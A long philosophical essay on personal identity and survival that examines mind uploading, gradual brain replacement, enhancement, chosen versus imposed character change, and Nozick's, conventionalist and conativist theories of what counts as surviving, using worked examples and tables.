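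When people replace an object's parts slowly, each new part has time to become one of the old parts that sustain the object. Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part counts as old after three units of time. He measures immanent causation by the share of old parts.

| Parts replaced per unit of time | Replaced after 10 units | Still new after 10 units | Level of immanent causation |
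|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 97% |
| 5 | 50 | 15 | 85% |
| 10 | 100 | 30 | 70% |

At the fastest of these rates, none of the original parts remains after ten units, but most of the replacements have settled in. If someone replaces all 100 parts at once, the level is zero. Weber concludes that gradual replacement leaves you with one brain that slowly turns into silicon, while instant replacement and scan-and-copy destroy your brain and supply another. If your survival depends on your brain, you could survive gradual replacement but not the other two.

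This is a good reply to Wiley and Koene because it shows that two identical products can have histories that differ in a way that matters. But the three units of time are only an assumption, and nobody knows how long a silicon neuron would need to become part of a working brain. If it needed a thousandth of a second, surgeons could safely work very fast. Weber also accepts that there must be either a sharp but unknowable limit or a range of cases with no definite answer, and notes that we already have to accept one or the other for trees and cars.

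The positive half of his argument is weaker. Weber calls the continuity of the brain and its functions the necessary condition for survival, but to show that you would survive the gradual method, he would also need continuity to be sufficient. He claims only that it is reasonable to prefer the gradual method, and that seems right. Mara could reasonably refuse M3 but consider having surgeons replace her neurons over several months, even if both would leave her with exactly the same artificial brain.

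### Two uploads who are both you

Wiley and Koene favour branching identity as the answer to the problem of Jake and his android. On this view, which Michael Cerullo has developed, a mind can split into several descendants, each with an equal claim to the original identity. If technicians uploaded Mara to two computers, she would continue as both uploads. No non-branching clause would be necessary, and a harmless scan would not kill anyone.

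The difficulty comes from the indiscernibility of identicals, the principle that if x and y are the same thing, whatever is true of x is true of y. One upload might be listening to music while the other is asleep, so they are not identical. But if each were identical to Mara, they would be identical to each other, because identity is transitive. Weir concludes that defenders of branching identity must either reject the principle or treat a person as a type, like a novel with many printed copies, and he finds both options counterintuitive. The second also faces Olson's objection that patterns do not change.

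Defenders could say instead that the uploads are Mara's descendants but not identical to her, and that having such descendants is what people want from survival. This position would be consistent, and the word "descendant" suggests it, but it would be hard to distinguish from Parfit's view of fission, on which everything that matters can continue without identity.

### Organisms and computers

Olson thinks problems about branching and copying are only symptoms of a deeper problem. If we could upload people by transferring information, he asks, how would bringing Wittgenstein back to life differ from making a replica of him? He imagines two societies that have the same scan of Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants a replica to answer questions about his work, because its members don't want to put the man himself through an interrogation. The Austrian society wants the real Wittgenstein,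 to attract visitors. There seems to be nothing the Austrians could do differently from the British to get the real man.

Olson argues that uploading can't move a person to a computer because human beings are material things. You can't send a shoe or a dog by telegraph, however complete your description of it, because moving a material thing involves moving some of its matter. We also appear to be animals, since what you see in a mirror is an animal exactly your size. Scanning may destroy that animal or leave it unharmed, but either way it doesn't travel to the computer. On this view, M3 could not be Mara, while M1 and M2 would both be her, however different they were.

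The usual objection to this view, known as animalism, is that you would seem to survive if surgeons kept your brain working and discarded the rest of your body. Some philosophers conclude that we are brains. But a brain is also a material object, so an upload wouldn't be you on that view either.

Olson's principle does not rule out gradual replacement as clearly, because he says a material thing can change all its parts, though not all at once. Weber adds that on the standard biological view you are an organism that doesn't need its original brain, so you could live on with a silicon one. But you would then be an animal with an artificial organ, and your heart and lungs would go on ageing. Coseru (2024), in *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*, prefers to think of organisms as processes and emphasises that living things generate and regulate themselves, whereas machines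 depend on factories, maintenance and power grids. If so, there is probably a limit to how much of an organism we can replace before it stops existing.

Olson considers one theory on which a person could survive uploading. Some philosophers think that objects have parts in time as well as in space, and that any such parts, however scattered, make up a further object. One such object would consist of your life until midnight and a computer's existence afterwards. But most such objects are not people, and Olson thinks this one would count as a person only if you had reason to care about its later stages as your own. To test this, he imagines that kidnappers scan his brain without harming him, create a computer person from the data, and let him choose whether they torture that person or the one with his body. He would choose to have the computer person tortured, even if he were entirely selfish.

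Most people would probably choose as he does. But someone who already believes he is his body will naturally try to protect it, so the choice may only reveal that belief. Olson says he is not very confident about this part of his case.

### Too much enhancement

Schneider also warns that even if you never leave your body, the person who remains after too many changes may not be you. She and Cody Turner imagine a shop that sells a set of brain enhancements called Merge, which would transfer all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. They argue that knowingly trading away an essential property, one you must keep in order to exist, would amount to suicide. A radical change in your memories or personality could end your existence if psychological continuity is essential to you, and so could replacing your brain if your brain is essential. Because philosophers have not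 settled which properties are essential, Turner and Schneider advise people to be humble about the question and to prefer biological enhancements to chips that replace parts of the brain.

This is sensible advice for cautious buyers, but how strong it is depends partly on how the enhancement proceeds. On the psychological criterion, five years might be slow enough for the customer to survive, though they would end up with very little in common with their original self.

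The philosopher Nicholas Agar worries about this kind of loss. According to an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he starts from the fact that we reconstruct memories rather than replay them. The brain stores an outline and fills in the rest from our background of knowledge, skills and interests. Agar suggests that Ronald Reagan may have forgotten he had been president because he lost much of the background he needed to reconstruct those years, rather than the stored outlines. A radically enhanced successor would have a very different background. The essayist had cycled 120 kilometres that morning and was proud of it, but his enhanced successor might find the ride too trivial to remember. Agar concludes that radical enhancement could weaken our ties to our own past, and that it would be wise not to take the risk.

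The example shows that the successor might not bother to remember the ride, even if it could. Most adults never think about learning to tie their shoelaces, and nobody thinks this threatens who they are. Still, a successor who found everything in your present life trivial would be unlikely to finish your novel or keep up your friendships. The essay compares deciding to enhance yourself to deciding to start smoking, because in both cases you hand control to a later self who may not share your aims.

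Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, accepts much of this and proposes to spread the changes over generations. Each generation would enhance itself moderately and treat the result as normal, and the next would start from there. Nobody would change radically from their own starting point, which Brennan sets at age two, and some of the enhancements would have to come before birth or in early childhood. After enough generations, there would be people whom we would regard as radically enhanced but who would have no break in their own lives to regret. These people would be our descendants, however, and Brennan admits that most of today's transhumanists would probably not benefit.

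### Weir's dilemma

This would seriously disappoint transhumanists, who usually say that they want to be there. Weir argues that this hope relies on two incompatible theories of identity.

1. Transhumanists want to become posthuman because they themselves would escape death and enjoy a far better life.
2. This is a good reason only if it matters greatly that the person who enjoys that life is you.
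3. It matters greatly only if non-reductionism is true.
4. Transhumanists think they can become posthuman because they think that a person's survival consists in psychological or physical patterns, which technology could preserve.
5. This is a good reason only if reductionism is true.
6. Reductionism and non-reductionism cannot both be true.
7. Therefore, transhumanists' reason for wanting to become posthuman and their reason for thinking it possible cannot both be good.

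Weir considers three ways out. In one, transhumanists accept non-reductionism, give up the reasoning in premise 4, and look for a new reason to think that uploading would preserve them. If each person is a soul, there is no limit in principle to the changes you could survive, and your survival would matter greatly. But nobody would know where your soul had gone. Chalmers's argument was the best hope of showing that it would stay with the silicon brain, and that argument doesn't work for people who believe in souls. Some transhumanists hope that a superintelligent AI will tell us which procedures are safe. Weir replies that an AI with any amount of computing power could not work out where souls are from physical and psychological facts, because on this view the facts about identity don't follow from them. This way out looks hopeless, and there is also little evidence for souls.

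Transhumanists could instead reject premise 1 and stop promising people their own survival. Bostrom has written that we might be satisfied if some parts of ourselves lived on and flourished, even if the result was no longer the same person. Hughes's position leads to a similar view, and Schneider notes that someone who does not believe in the self might still want to add more intelligence to the universe. Weir objects that transhumanists would have to give up much of what makes their case attractive. Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" is signed by the reader's possible future self, and he has appealed to the 150,000 people who die each day without access to the technology. Weir sees no appeal in leaving digital replicas of himself behind. He is probably right that many people would lose interest, but that would only make the revised position unpopular. A transhumanist who sincerely held it would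 still escape the dilemma.

The remaining option is to keep reductionism and reject premise 3. Weir dismisses Sosa's, Johnston's and Lewis's attempts to show that reductionists can value their own survival, and he answers Sosa with an analogy. If you prized amethyst because you believed it prevented drunkenness, and then learned that it is only violet quartz, it would be reasonable to stop prizing it. Similarly, he thinks, someone who learns that her survival consists only in certain continuities can reasonably stop caring about it so much.

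The analogy works only if people care about their futures because they believe in something like a soul. Some may, but others care because they want to see their children grow up, finish their work and go on enjoying things, and a successor with the right continuities could do all of this. To establish premise 3, Weir needs something close to Parfit's extreme claim, that only a further fact could give us reason for special concern about our futures. A transhumanist who is a reductionist could accept the moderate claim instead. She would have to admit that having two uploads was no worse than having one and that survival was less absolute than she used to think, but not that survival was unimportant. So premise 3 seems to be the one to reject.

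Weir also argues that if the continuities are what we value, we should choose enhancements that preserve as many of them as possible, and those will be conservative ones. But people can also value other things, and how little continuity they should accept depends on the alternative. A healthy thirty-year-old who can keep nearly all of her memories and values by doing nothing has good reason to be wary of an upload that would keep half. If she were dying, she would have more reason to accept it, because refusing would preserve none of them.

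## Does it matter that you chose the change?

Parfit and most transhumanists judge a successor by how much of the original person's mind or body it keeps. They give little weight to who made the change, though many people think this matters a good deal. A woman who has made herself brave seems to differ from one whom somebody else made brave while she slept, even if both now act exactly alike.

Suppose Nora, Felix and Idris were all timid and cared mostly about being liked. Nora spent twelve years changing. She joined a debating club, found work helping tenants stand up to their landlords, and sought out friends who were braver than she was. Felix paid for a single operation, still hypothetical today, and woke up with the character Nora had worked for. A surgeon drugged Idris and performed the same operation on him without his consent. All three are now brave and blunt, care more about justice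 than about being liked, and remember their timid years.

On a brute-physical criterion, all three have survived. On a psychological criterion, Nora has survived because she changed slowly, and whether Felix and Idris have survived depends on how much the operation changed in one day. Choice makes only a small difference here. Felix intended to become brave and then did, and a fulfilled intention is one of the direct links that make up psychological connectedness. Idris lacks that link, but it is one among thousands, so it could matter only in a borderline case. Anyone who thinks choosing the change matters more than this must either give such links extra weight or be asking a different question.

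### One body and one life

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), a Kantian reply to Parfit, Christine Korsgaard gives extra weight to changes you choose. She grants for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes you the same subject of experiences as whoever has your body next year, but argues that you still have practical reasons to regard that person as the same agent as you.

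She begins with what makes you one agent at a single moment. One patient whose brain hemispheres no longer communicated normally tried to hug his wife with one hand while fending her off with the other. If such conflicts between the two halves of your brain were never resolved, neither half could get anything done. You have to act as one agent because you have only one body. You also deliberate as one. When your desires conflict, you choose among them for reasons you regard as your own, rather than just waiting to see which desire is strongest.

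Korsgaard then extends the argument over time. Most of what people care about, such as careers, friendships and families, takes years. If a series of agents occupied your body one after another, each would need the others' cooperation to have any kind of life. Korsgaard thinks even this description makes the present agent sound too independent, because almost any choice you make now already extends into the future. A student has little reason to revise for an exam unless she identifies with the person who will sit it. Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," which reverses the usual assumption that each of us leads one life because each of us is one person.

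Parfit compared people to nations, but Korsgaard prefers to compare them to states. A state exists when the people who share a territory have adopted a way of making decisions together. People who live side by side urgently need a state, even though it isn't an extra entity, and she thinks the mental functions that share a body need unity even more.

On this view, people author their own lives, so some psychological links count for more than others. Korsgaard gives more weight to beliefs and desires that someone has examined and decided to keep than to those left over from childhood. In philosophers' stories about mad surgeons who alter people's characters, she suspects that the victims seem to lose their identity partly because the change comes from outside. If they had arranged it themselves, they might have become very different without becoming different people. The method doesn't matter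 much to her. A coward who sincerely wants courage may get it from surgery or medication instead of practice, as long as the courage is real. So Nora and Felix keep the continuity Korsgaard has in mind, and Idris does not.

The need to act as a single agent does not support this verdict on Idris. He also wakes up with one body and has to decide what to do with it, and he still has rent to pay and a daughter to bring up. Korsgaard says her argument supports a physical criterion of identity, at least while human bodies remain the basic units of action, and by that criterion he is the same agent as before. He is not, however, the author of his new character. Korsgaard explains why authorship matters by appealing to what matters to her in her own identity, which is closer to characterisation than to fact.

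Choosing a change does not by itself make the resulting person you, either. Parents who deliberately bring up a child to be brave do not become the child. If a man ordered the operation at the far end of Parfit's Combined Spectrum, the resulting replica of Greta Garbo would not be him just because he ordered it. Felix changed himself only if the man who woke up is the man who booked the operation. Otherwise, he arranged for somebody else to take over his body. *Korsgaard's Kantian view of personal identity* (1999), a set of Pomona College course notes, includes a related doubt: conclusions reached from the practical standpoint seem to presuppose some conclusions about the facts.

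Korsgaard can reply that facts about identity do not settle what anyone has reason to do. Even if Felix is the same man by every theoretical measure, he still has to decide whether his future desires give him reasons now. This is a good reply, but it means that her account explains which changes a person can regard as her own doing and adds little to what Parfit said about whether she remains the same person. The account is also incomplete, as Korsgaard acknowledges, because she doesn't say how to classify someone who changes drastically after a tragedy or trauma. A widower, for example, did not choose his wife's death, but he may be partly responsible for whether it made him bitter or kind.

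### Whose character is it?

Schechtman's narrative account applies more directly to characterisation. Nora's courage clearly belongs in her life story. Felix can explain why he wanted to be brave, but Schechtman's view of deep brain stimulation suggests that his courage fits less securely, because a surgeon produced it directly in his brain. At first, Idris can say only that a stranger did this to him. But if he spends the next ten years defending tenants and is proud of it, his courage will gradually find a place in his story, as exile or blindness might in someone else's. Galen Strawson, a British philosopher who rejects narrative views, thinks that people tend to revise their life stories without noticing. Schechtman's requirement that the story fit the facts offers some protection against this. Idris may truthfully say that he has made the courage his own, but not that he wanted it all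 along.

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt looked instead at how a person's desires are organised. People have first-order desires to do things and second-order desires about which first-order desires should move them. An unwilling addict wants the drug but doesn't want that desire to win. A willing addict is content with the craving and would do whatever was necessary to get it back if he lost it, according to *Frankfurt's Theory* (Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi). A third addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has no preference about which desire wins. On Frankfurt's account, a desire is fully someone's own when he identifies with it by wanting it to move him.

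If Nora, Felix and Idris all now want their courage to move them, Frankfurt's account gives the same result for all three. Frankfurt accepted this kind of result. In a passage quoted in *Moral Responsibility*, he wrote that how a person came to identify with the motives behind his actions is irrelevant to his freedom and responsibility. His account therefore answers a version of the characterisation question without reference to the past.

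Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, objects that nobody acquires a new value just by approving of it. We evaluate ourselves using the values we already have, and someone may conclude that she ought to care about politics but still not care. If she tries to make herself care, she faces a dilemma that Callard adapts from Strawson. If the new value follows from her old ones, she has only worked out the implications of who she already was. If it doesn't, it came to her by accident or from outside, and she did not create it.

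Callard's solution is aspiration, in which someone works towards a value she has only begun to grasp. A student who wants to love classical music may pinch herself to stay awake at a concert, which makes sense only as a step towards being able to listen without pinching herself. She doesn't yet know enough to approve of her future self in advance, but she hopes that self would approve of her, and she uses it as the standard for judging her present efforts. Teachers help, but she relies on them less and less.

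Nora could be an aspirant, since twelve years ago she had only a vague sense of why anyone would put justice before being liked. Felix is more like one of Callard's patients, who know they want a cure and can leave the rest to the doctor. He already valued courage, so acquiring it was not self-creation in her sense. If the operation also gave him a concern for justice that he had no inkling of, he owes that value to the surgeon. Callard analyses the self in terms of what a person values and assumes that someone already existed to do the creating, so her account is also about characterisation.

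*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a critical review of Callard's book, objects that her aspirants seem to have only intellectual respect for their pursuits and no desire for them. The objection has some merit, because Nora may simply have enjoyed her first argument with a landlord and wanted another. But that would only make her progress less of a struggle. Unlike Felix, she would still have taken part in it over many years.

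| Account | Nora: years of effort | Felix: chosen operation | Idris: imposed operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korsgaard | her own change | his own change | not his own |
| Schechtman | fits her story | fits less securely | may fit later |
| Frankfurt | hers if she endorses it | his if he endorses it | his if he endorses it |
| Callard | self-creation | acting on a value he already had | intrusion from outside |

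None of this shows that Idris no longer exists. His operation and Felix's could have been physically identical, and it is hard to believe that one man survived and the other died only because one of them had signed a consent form.

### A pacifist who sells his pacifism

People can choose every step of a change without choosing the result. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, a 2012 essay on the website LessWrong, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines that someone offers Gandhi a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses, even for a million dollars, because he doesn't want people to die. Someone then offers him a million dollars to take a pill that would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. A man with 99 per cent of Gandhi's pacifism is very unlikely to hurt anyone, and the money could save lives, so Gandhi accepts. He then gets the same offer again.

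Alexander supposes that each Gandhi is comfortable with a successor up to five percentage points more murderous than himself. The original Gandhi might therefore, on reflection, be willing to take five pills and stop. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth has only 95 per cent of the original reluctance to kill, and he thinks that 90 per cent would be fine. His successor would accept 85, and so on until someone who still looks like Gandhi is killing people.

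We could judge such a series by step-by-step approval, where each self approves the next change, by advance approval, where the first self approves the final result, or by retrospective approval, where the final self approves in hindsight. Each pill removes one percentage point of Gandhi's original reluctance, and at every stage he will accept a loss of up to five points, so he always approves the next pill. But the original Gandhi approves of the final result only if he takes five pills or fewer.

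| Pills taken | Reluctance left | Does he approve the next pill? | Would the original Gandhi approve of him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | yes | yes |
| 5 | 95% | yes | yes |
| 6 | 94% | yes | no |
| 50 | 50% | yes | no |
| 99 | 1% | yes | no |

Step-by-step approval holds for every pill, while advance approval fails from the sixth pill onwards. They differ because approval, like the connectedness in the row of ten modifications, is not transitive. The last Gandhi would probably also approve in retrospect, since he has a hundred million dollars and no objection to murder. Even the 95 per cent Gandhi considers the original a "stuck-up goody-goody".

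On the question of fact, the murderer is presumably Gandhi, because he has Gandhi's body and memories and no single pill altered much. His earlier pacifism would not get him acquitted in court. He also chose every pill. If choosing each change is enough for authorship, he is the author of his murderous character, even though it would have horrified the man who took the first pill. Korsgaard can give a better answer, because she thinks that carrying out a plan of life depends on cooperation between earlier and later selves. The original Gandhi planned to live without violence, and by the end his later selves have stopped cooperating with that plan.

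Alexander suggests that Gandhi could set a limit in advance by swearing to take only five pills, or by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Five is somewhat arbitrary, but a limit can work simply because everyone involved treats it as special. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence. The commitment has to be hard to undo, because the 95 per cent Gandhi will want to move the limit to 90. Alexander finds the same pattern in staying up to play a computer game. Ten more minutes seem harmless at midnight and just as harmless at 12:10, so the player needs to decide earlier in the evening to stop at midnight.

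Advance approval is sometimes the wrong test. Consider a bigot who slowly gets to know his neighbours and becomes a little less hostile each year. At the start he would have been disgusted by the man he becomes, yet he has no good reason to guard against the change. Nora could not have given informed approval at the start either, because she did not yet understand what she was working towards. Callard's aspirants rely on retrospective approval, the judgement of the person they hope to become. This test is risky too, because a recruit to a violent sect could also pinch himself to stay awake during the sermons and later be grateful that he did. Some philosophers appeal instead to the approval of an idealised self, who is better informed than any of the actual ones.

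### When the operation includes the approval

Retrospective approval is even less reliable when the procedure produces it. Suppose the surgeon also adjusted Idris's brain so that he would be delighted with the result. His delight would be a sign that the surgeon was competent, but not that the change was good for him or true to anything he cared about.

A person's approval of a change is not evidence that she changed for the better if the change guarantees approval. Suppose that, after ordinary changes, 80 per cent of people who changed for the better approve of the change, as do 40 per cent of those who changed for the worse. Learning that someone approves then doubles the odds that she changed for the better. If an operation makes everyone approve, learning that someone approves doesn't change the odds. Regret would be more informative, because it would have occurred despite an operation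 designed to prevent it.

This is a problem for Frankfurt in particular. Alfred Mele imagines that manipulators secretly turn a woman named Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. If Manson endorses his own motives, so does Beth. As Cyr (2018) observes in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, Frankfurt's account depends only on a person's psychological structure at the time of action, so it can't distinguish between them. A defender of Frankfurt could accept that Beth is as responsible as Manson for what she now does. Even so, her approval is no evidence that the earlier Beth had any reason to welcome the change, because the manipulators made sure that she would approve.

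The natural reply is that upbringing does the same thing. Parents teach their children to be honest and also to be glad that they are honest. If approval instilled by others is worthless, nearly everyone's approval of their own character may be worthless too. The philosopher Derk Pereboom argued in a similar way about responsibility. In the first of his four cases, a neuroscientist makes Professor Plum decide to commit murder by interfering directly with his brain. The later cases involve subtler influences, and the last is something like the ordinary formation of character. According to an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Pereboom holds that these differences are irrelevant and that Plum is not responsible in any of the cases. One could also reason in the opposite direction and conclude that manipulated people are responsible because people with ordinary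 upbringings are.

One suggestion for separating upbringing from manipulation is that manipulation bypasses a person's capacities to assess, endorse and sustain her own values. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* notes that defenders of this test don't have to say that every such influence removes responsibility, since many things affect us this way in daily life. The test works well for Idris, who was unconscious, but less well for a three-year-old, who has few of these capacities to bypass.

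Robert Noggle asks whether a change grows intelligibly out of a person's core attitudes. If it doesn't, as with "nefarious brain surgery", and is radical enough, he thinks we might properly say that one self has been destroyed and replaced by another. As Callard points out, this makes it hard to see how anyone could acquire a really new value except by a kind of assault. She puts more weight on participation. Parents and teachers usually can't give someone a new value unless that person does part of the work, and they do less as the person does more.

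Two other differences seem important. A small child has no settled adult values for her parents to erase, whereas Idris had forty years of them. And a child with a decent upbringing can later question what her parents taught her, as many teenagers do. If she still approves of it at thirty, after meeting people who live differently, she has encountered reasons that could have changed her mind. On this view, an upbringing that punished every doubt would be closer to Idris's operation than to Nora's childhood, which seems right.

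Felix falls somewhere in between, because he used all his faculties to choose the operation, but it bypassed them when it changed him. His consent beforehand is better evidence than his satisfaction afterwards, provided that he knew what he was getting. He could make his later opinion more useful by asking the surgeon to give him courage without changing his attitude towards having it, so that he could still object if he woke up brave and hated it.

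## Can a person or a community decide what counts as surviving?

Felix chose his operation, but neither a brute-physical nor a psychological criterion gives him any say in whether the man who woke up was Felix. Some philosophers think people do have a say, because what counts as surviving depends partly on what a person cares about, or on how her community treats people over time. If they are right, the concern behind Mara's sentence about memory could help make it true that M2 would not be her.

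### Nozick's closest continuer

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave concern a part in his closest continuer theory, published in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). As Barrette explains in *The Rationality of Self-Revolutions* (2008), your continuer is someone whose properties grew out of yours, for example because yours caused them. A later person is you if she is your continuer, is close enough to you, and is closer than any rival. In *Mindscan*, the android has Jake Sullivan's mind, but the man with the tumour has both Jake's mind and Jake's body, so he is probably the closer continuer. If the old body had died during the scan, the android might have been Jake.

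Whether the android is Jake therefore depends on what happens to somebody else, a kind of dependence Parfit found hard to accept in fission. Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, argues that the theory is still metaphysical, although "person" can look like a merely practical label because the theory rules out fission for persons but allows it for human beings.

If two continuers are equally close to you, neither is you, but you might still care about them. Nozick suggested that people who care about something, such as identity, can also care about whatever relation comes closest to it in the circumstances. He called this looking at the world through "Platonic glasses".

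Closeness has several dimensions, and Nozick thought that how much a person cares about each one determines its weight. Suppose Mara considers memories, values and body. A successor scores 1 for keeping one of these and 0 for losing it, and M2, who keeps only a few memories, scores 0.2 on that dimension. Whatever Mara cares about most gets 60 per cent of the weight, and the other two dimensions get 20 per cent each.

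| Successor | Closeness if memories matter most | Closeness if values matter most |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| M2 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| M3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If "close enough" means 0.7, M1 and M3 would each be Mara on the first set of weights, and M2 and M3 on the second. The numbers are only an illustration of how two people could face the same operation with different prospects of surviving it. *Putting your money where your self is* (Woike, Collard and Hood, 2020) describes an experiment, based on Nozick's theory, to measure such weights. Participants imagined accidents that split a person into two continuers, and decided how to allocate compensation. The researchers compared the weight participants gave to memories, psychology, bodies, social networks and possessions.

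Nozick thought that people assign their weights rather than discover them by looking inside themselves. Each decision works like a court precedent, committing them for the time being to similar decisions later.

### Custom and concern

Conventionalists say the community decides what counts as surviving. A hypothetical teletransporter scans a traveller, destroys his body and builds an exact copy at his destination. In one country, the traveller's debts, job and marriage pass to whoever steps out. In another, officials register that man as a newcomer and open the traveller's will. A conventionalist can say that travellers survive in the first country and die in the second, although the machines are identical.

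Conventions about what counts as surviving need not be as arbitrary as the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, in *Conativism about Personal Identity*, point out that human psychology and evolution may have left us little room to treat one another very differently. They count Schechtman's later work as a form of conventionalism, although Schechtman denies that it is up to us what keeps a person in existence. In their view, an account is conventionalist if the practices it relies on depend on our attitudes, whether or not we could choose to change them.

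Conventionalism offers little comfort to a traveller who dreads teletransportation as he dreads death, even if his neighbours and his bank would accept the copy as him. Conativists hold that survival depends instead on the person's own desires and concerns. In an example from Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, Martha expects to survive teletransportation and Phyllida does not. They agree about everything the machine does and about what "survive" means, and neither believes in souls, yet they still disagree. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller conclude that the only remaining difference is what the two women care about, and that each is right about herself.

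Conativists think the machine would kill Phyllida because of her attitudes, including her dread of it, whereas we would normally say she dreads it because she thinks it would kill her. Physical continuity, psychological continuity and various similarities link people to their successors whatever anyone wants. Martha anticipates certain future experiences in the special way that people anticipate their own, and she regards certain past people as her origin. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller take these attitudes to be basic, so they don't rest on a prior belief about who is who. Martha's attitudes follow psychological continuity, so for her, surviving consists in psychological continuity. Phyllida's follow physical continuity, which the machine breaks, so it would kill her.

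Conativism guarantees that survival matters, since a relation counts as survival only if the person cares about it. Parfit separated identity from what matters, and Braddon-Mitchell and Miller want to keep survival and concern together. But on the version they find most attractive, nothing as complex as a person is numerically identical from one time to another. On that version, a life is a series of short-lived stages, and "the same person" stands for a relation between them. An animalist such as Olson could agree that Martha's concern follows psychological continuity and still insist that Martha is an animal and that the machine destroys that animal. So conativism answers the question of concern more convincingly than the question of fact.

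Miller's *Assessor Relative Conativism* lists the view in Mark Johnston's *Surviving Death* (2010) among those on which an individual's own attitudes settle what that individual survives. Similar ideas appear in blog posts. Holden Karnofsky writes in *What counts as death?* that a new person replaces him at every moment, and that he cares about future Holdens much as he cares about friends, because they will carry on his projects and relationships. He would not mind if someone vaporised him and made a copy elsewhere. Another post, *existential self-determination*, also gives up lasting identity, and imagines an AI that takes account of present minds' wishes about which future minds should exist. Neither post claims that caring about a successor makes it numerically the same person.

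### Surviving to degree 0.9

In *Surviving, to Some Degree* (2020), Braddon-Mitchell and Miller argue that survival comes in degrees because people care about their futures to varying degrees. They imagine a mining company that scans its miners and, if a collapse kills one of them, builds a duplicate from the latest scan. The duplicate remembers nothing after the scan. One miner, Freddie, takes more risks than he would without a backup, but fewer than he would if nothing could hurt him. They suggest that he regards the duplicate as himself to some degree between 0 and 1, and that the degree falls as the scan gets older.

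Suppose Freddie can take a job that carries an 80 per cent risk of a fatal collapse and will bring 100 units of well-being to him or his duplicate. He could go for coffee instead, which is worth 50 units. To compare the options, he multiplies each benefit by its probability and by the degree to which the person who receives it would be him.

| Age of the scan | Degree to which the duplicate is Freddie | Value of mining | Value of coffee |
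|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | 0.9 | (0.8 × 0.9 × 100) + (0.2 × 100) = 92 | 50 |
| Nine months | 0.25 | (0.8 × 0.25 × 100) + (0.2 × 100) = 40 | 50 |

Freddie should take the job in the first case and refuse it in the second. The options are equally good when the degree is 0.375. If the degree falls steadily from 1 to 0 over a year, he should start refusing after about seven and a half months.

The calculation leaves out the rest of Freddie's life. Suppose his remaining years are worth 1,000 units to whoever lives them. With a recent scan, mining is then worth (0.8 × 0.9 × 1,100) + (0.2 × 1,100) = 1,012, and coffee is worth 1,050. He should go for coffee even when the duplicate would be nine-tenths him, because losing a tenth of a whole life matters more than a day's pay. This is a problem for the example rather than for the idea that survival comes in degrees. It suggests that someone who thought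 this way would be much more cautious than Freddie.

Freddie might instead be cautious because he thinks the duplicate would be wholly him but would deserve compensation for its lost memories. To test this, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller propose telling Freddie that he will come back from either an old scan or a new one, with equal chances, and asking him to divide a reward between the two possible duplicates in advance. If he is concerned about compensation, he should give more to the duplicate from the old scan. They predict that many people would favour the newer one, but they had no results to report.

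Freddie might instead think survival is all or nothing but be unsure whether he would survive. A 25 per cent chance that the duplicate is wholly Freddie gives the same figures as certainty that it is a quarter Freddie. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller accept that someone could explain his choices this way. They object that the explanation requires a hidden cut-off, which they see no reason to believe in, and that many people have no beliefs about where it would be. Freddie's choices therefore give little support to degrees of survival unless one is already drawn to conativism.

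Degrees of survival are also hard to assign when there are two successors. If each could be you to degree 1, you would have reason to make as many copies of yourself as possible, so Braddon-Mitchell and Miller cap the total at 1. They say that someone with $1,000 to share between two equally good successors would naturally give $500 to each, and that each is therefore half her. But a mother might divide her savings equally between two children without caring about either any less than she would about an only child, so how people split money may not show how much they care.

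Very small degrees raise a similar problem. If a duplicate would be only a billionth Annie but extraordinarily happy, the arithmetic could favour destroying Annie's healthy body to create it. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller reply that humans can enjoy only so much, and that Annie could not tell so tiny a degree from zero. The second reply brings back a kind of cut-off, although one that depends on what Annie can detect rather than on a hidden fact.

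### Could you survive as a stranger?

Conativists hold that concern decides who survives, but they deny that a dying man could save himself by deciding to care about a stranger in Peru. They argue that people can't choose the relevant attitudes at will. The dying man can't make himself dread the stranger's next dentist visit as if it were his own. Ordinary love isn't enough either, because a father may care more about his daughter's future than about his own, yet he doesn't expect to feel her toothache and doesn't feel guilty for lies she told.

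Suppose, though, that the man really did look forward to the stranger's experiences as his own. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller argue that a relation can count as survival only if someone who was fully rational and knew the relevant facts could centre these attitudes on it. Nobody could rationally look forward to the experiences of a rubbish bin, since it has none, so nobody can survive as one.

This limit could exclude too much. A body can go on existing as a corpse, which has no experiences either. If that disqualifies a relation, it rules out bodily continuity and Phyllida's criterion too. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller also offer a weaker limit that excludes things that could not easily have had a mind, such as rubbish bins, but allows a human being in a vegetative state.

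Neither limit clearly excludes the stranger in Peru, who has plenty of experiences. Conativists can't call the dying man irrational on the grounds that the stranger isn't him, since on their view no independent fact settles whether the stranger is him. They could say that no informed and rational person would have such attitudes. This is probably true of nearly everyone, but if someone did have them, conativists would have to accept that he survives.

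Kovacs has a better reply in *Diachronic Self-making*. He thinks that how long each thing lasts doesn't depend on what anyone thinks or wants, and that a person's attitudes settle only which of these things the word "I" refers to. In the same way, friends can decide whether "this evening" includes the walk home without making the night any longer. The theory therefore involves no magic, but it also offers the dying man less comfort, because his body will stop working at the same moment whatever he means by "I".

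People can also be wrong about what they care about. Conativism allows for this because a person's concern counts, not their description of it. Suppose a man refuses a general anaesthetic because he believes he can't survive a break in consciousness. Someone points out that he is unconscious for part of every night, and his dread disappears. His earlier attitude depended on ignorance, so it did not settle what he could survive. Mara's sentence is likewise only evidence of what she cares about, and whether an adviser should accept it is a separate question.

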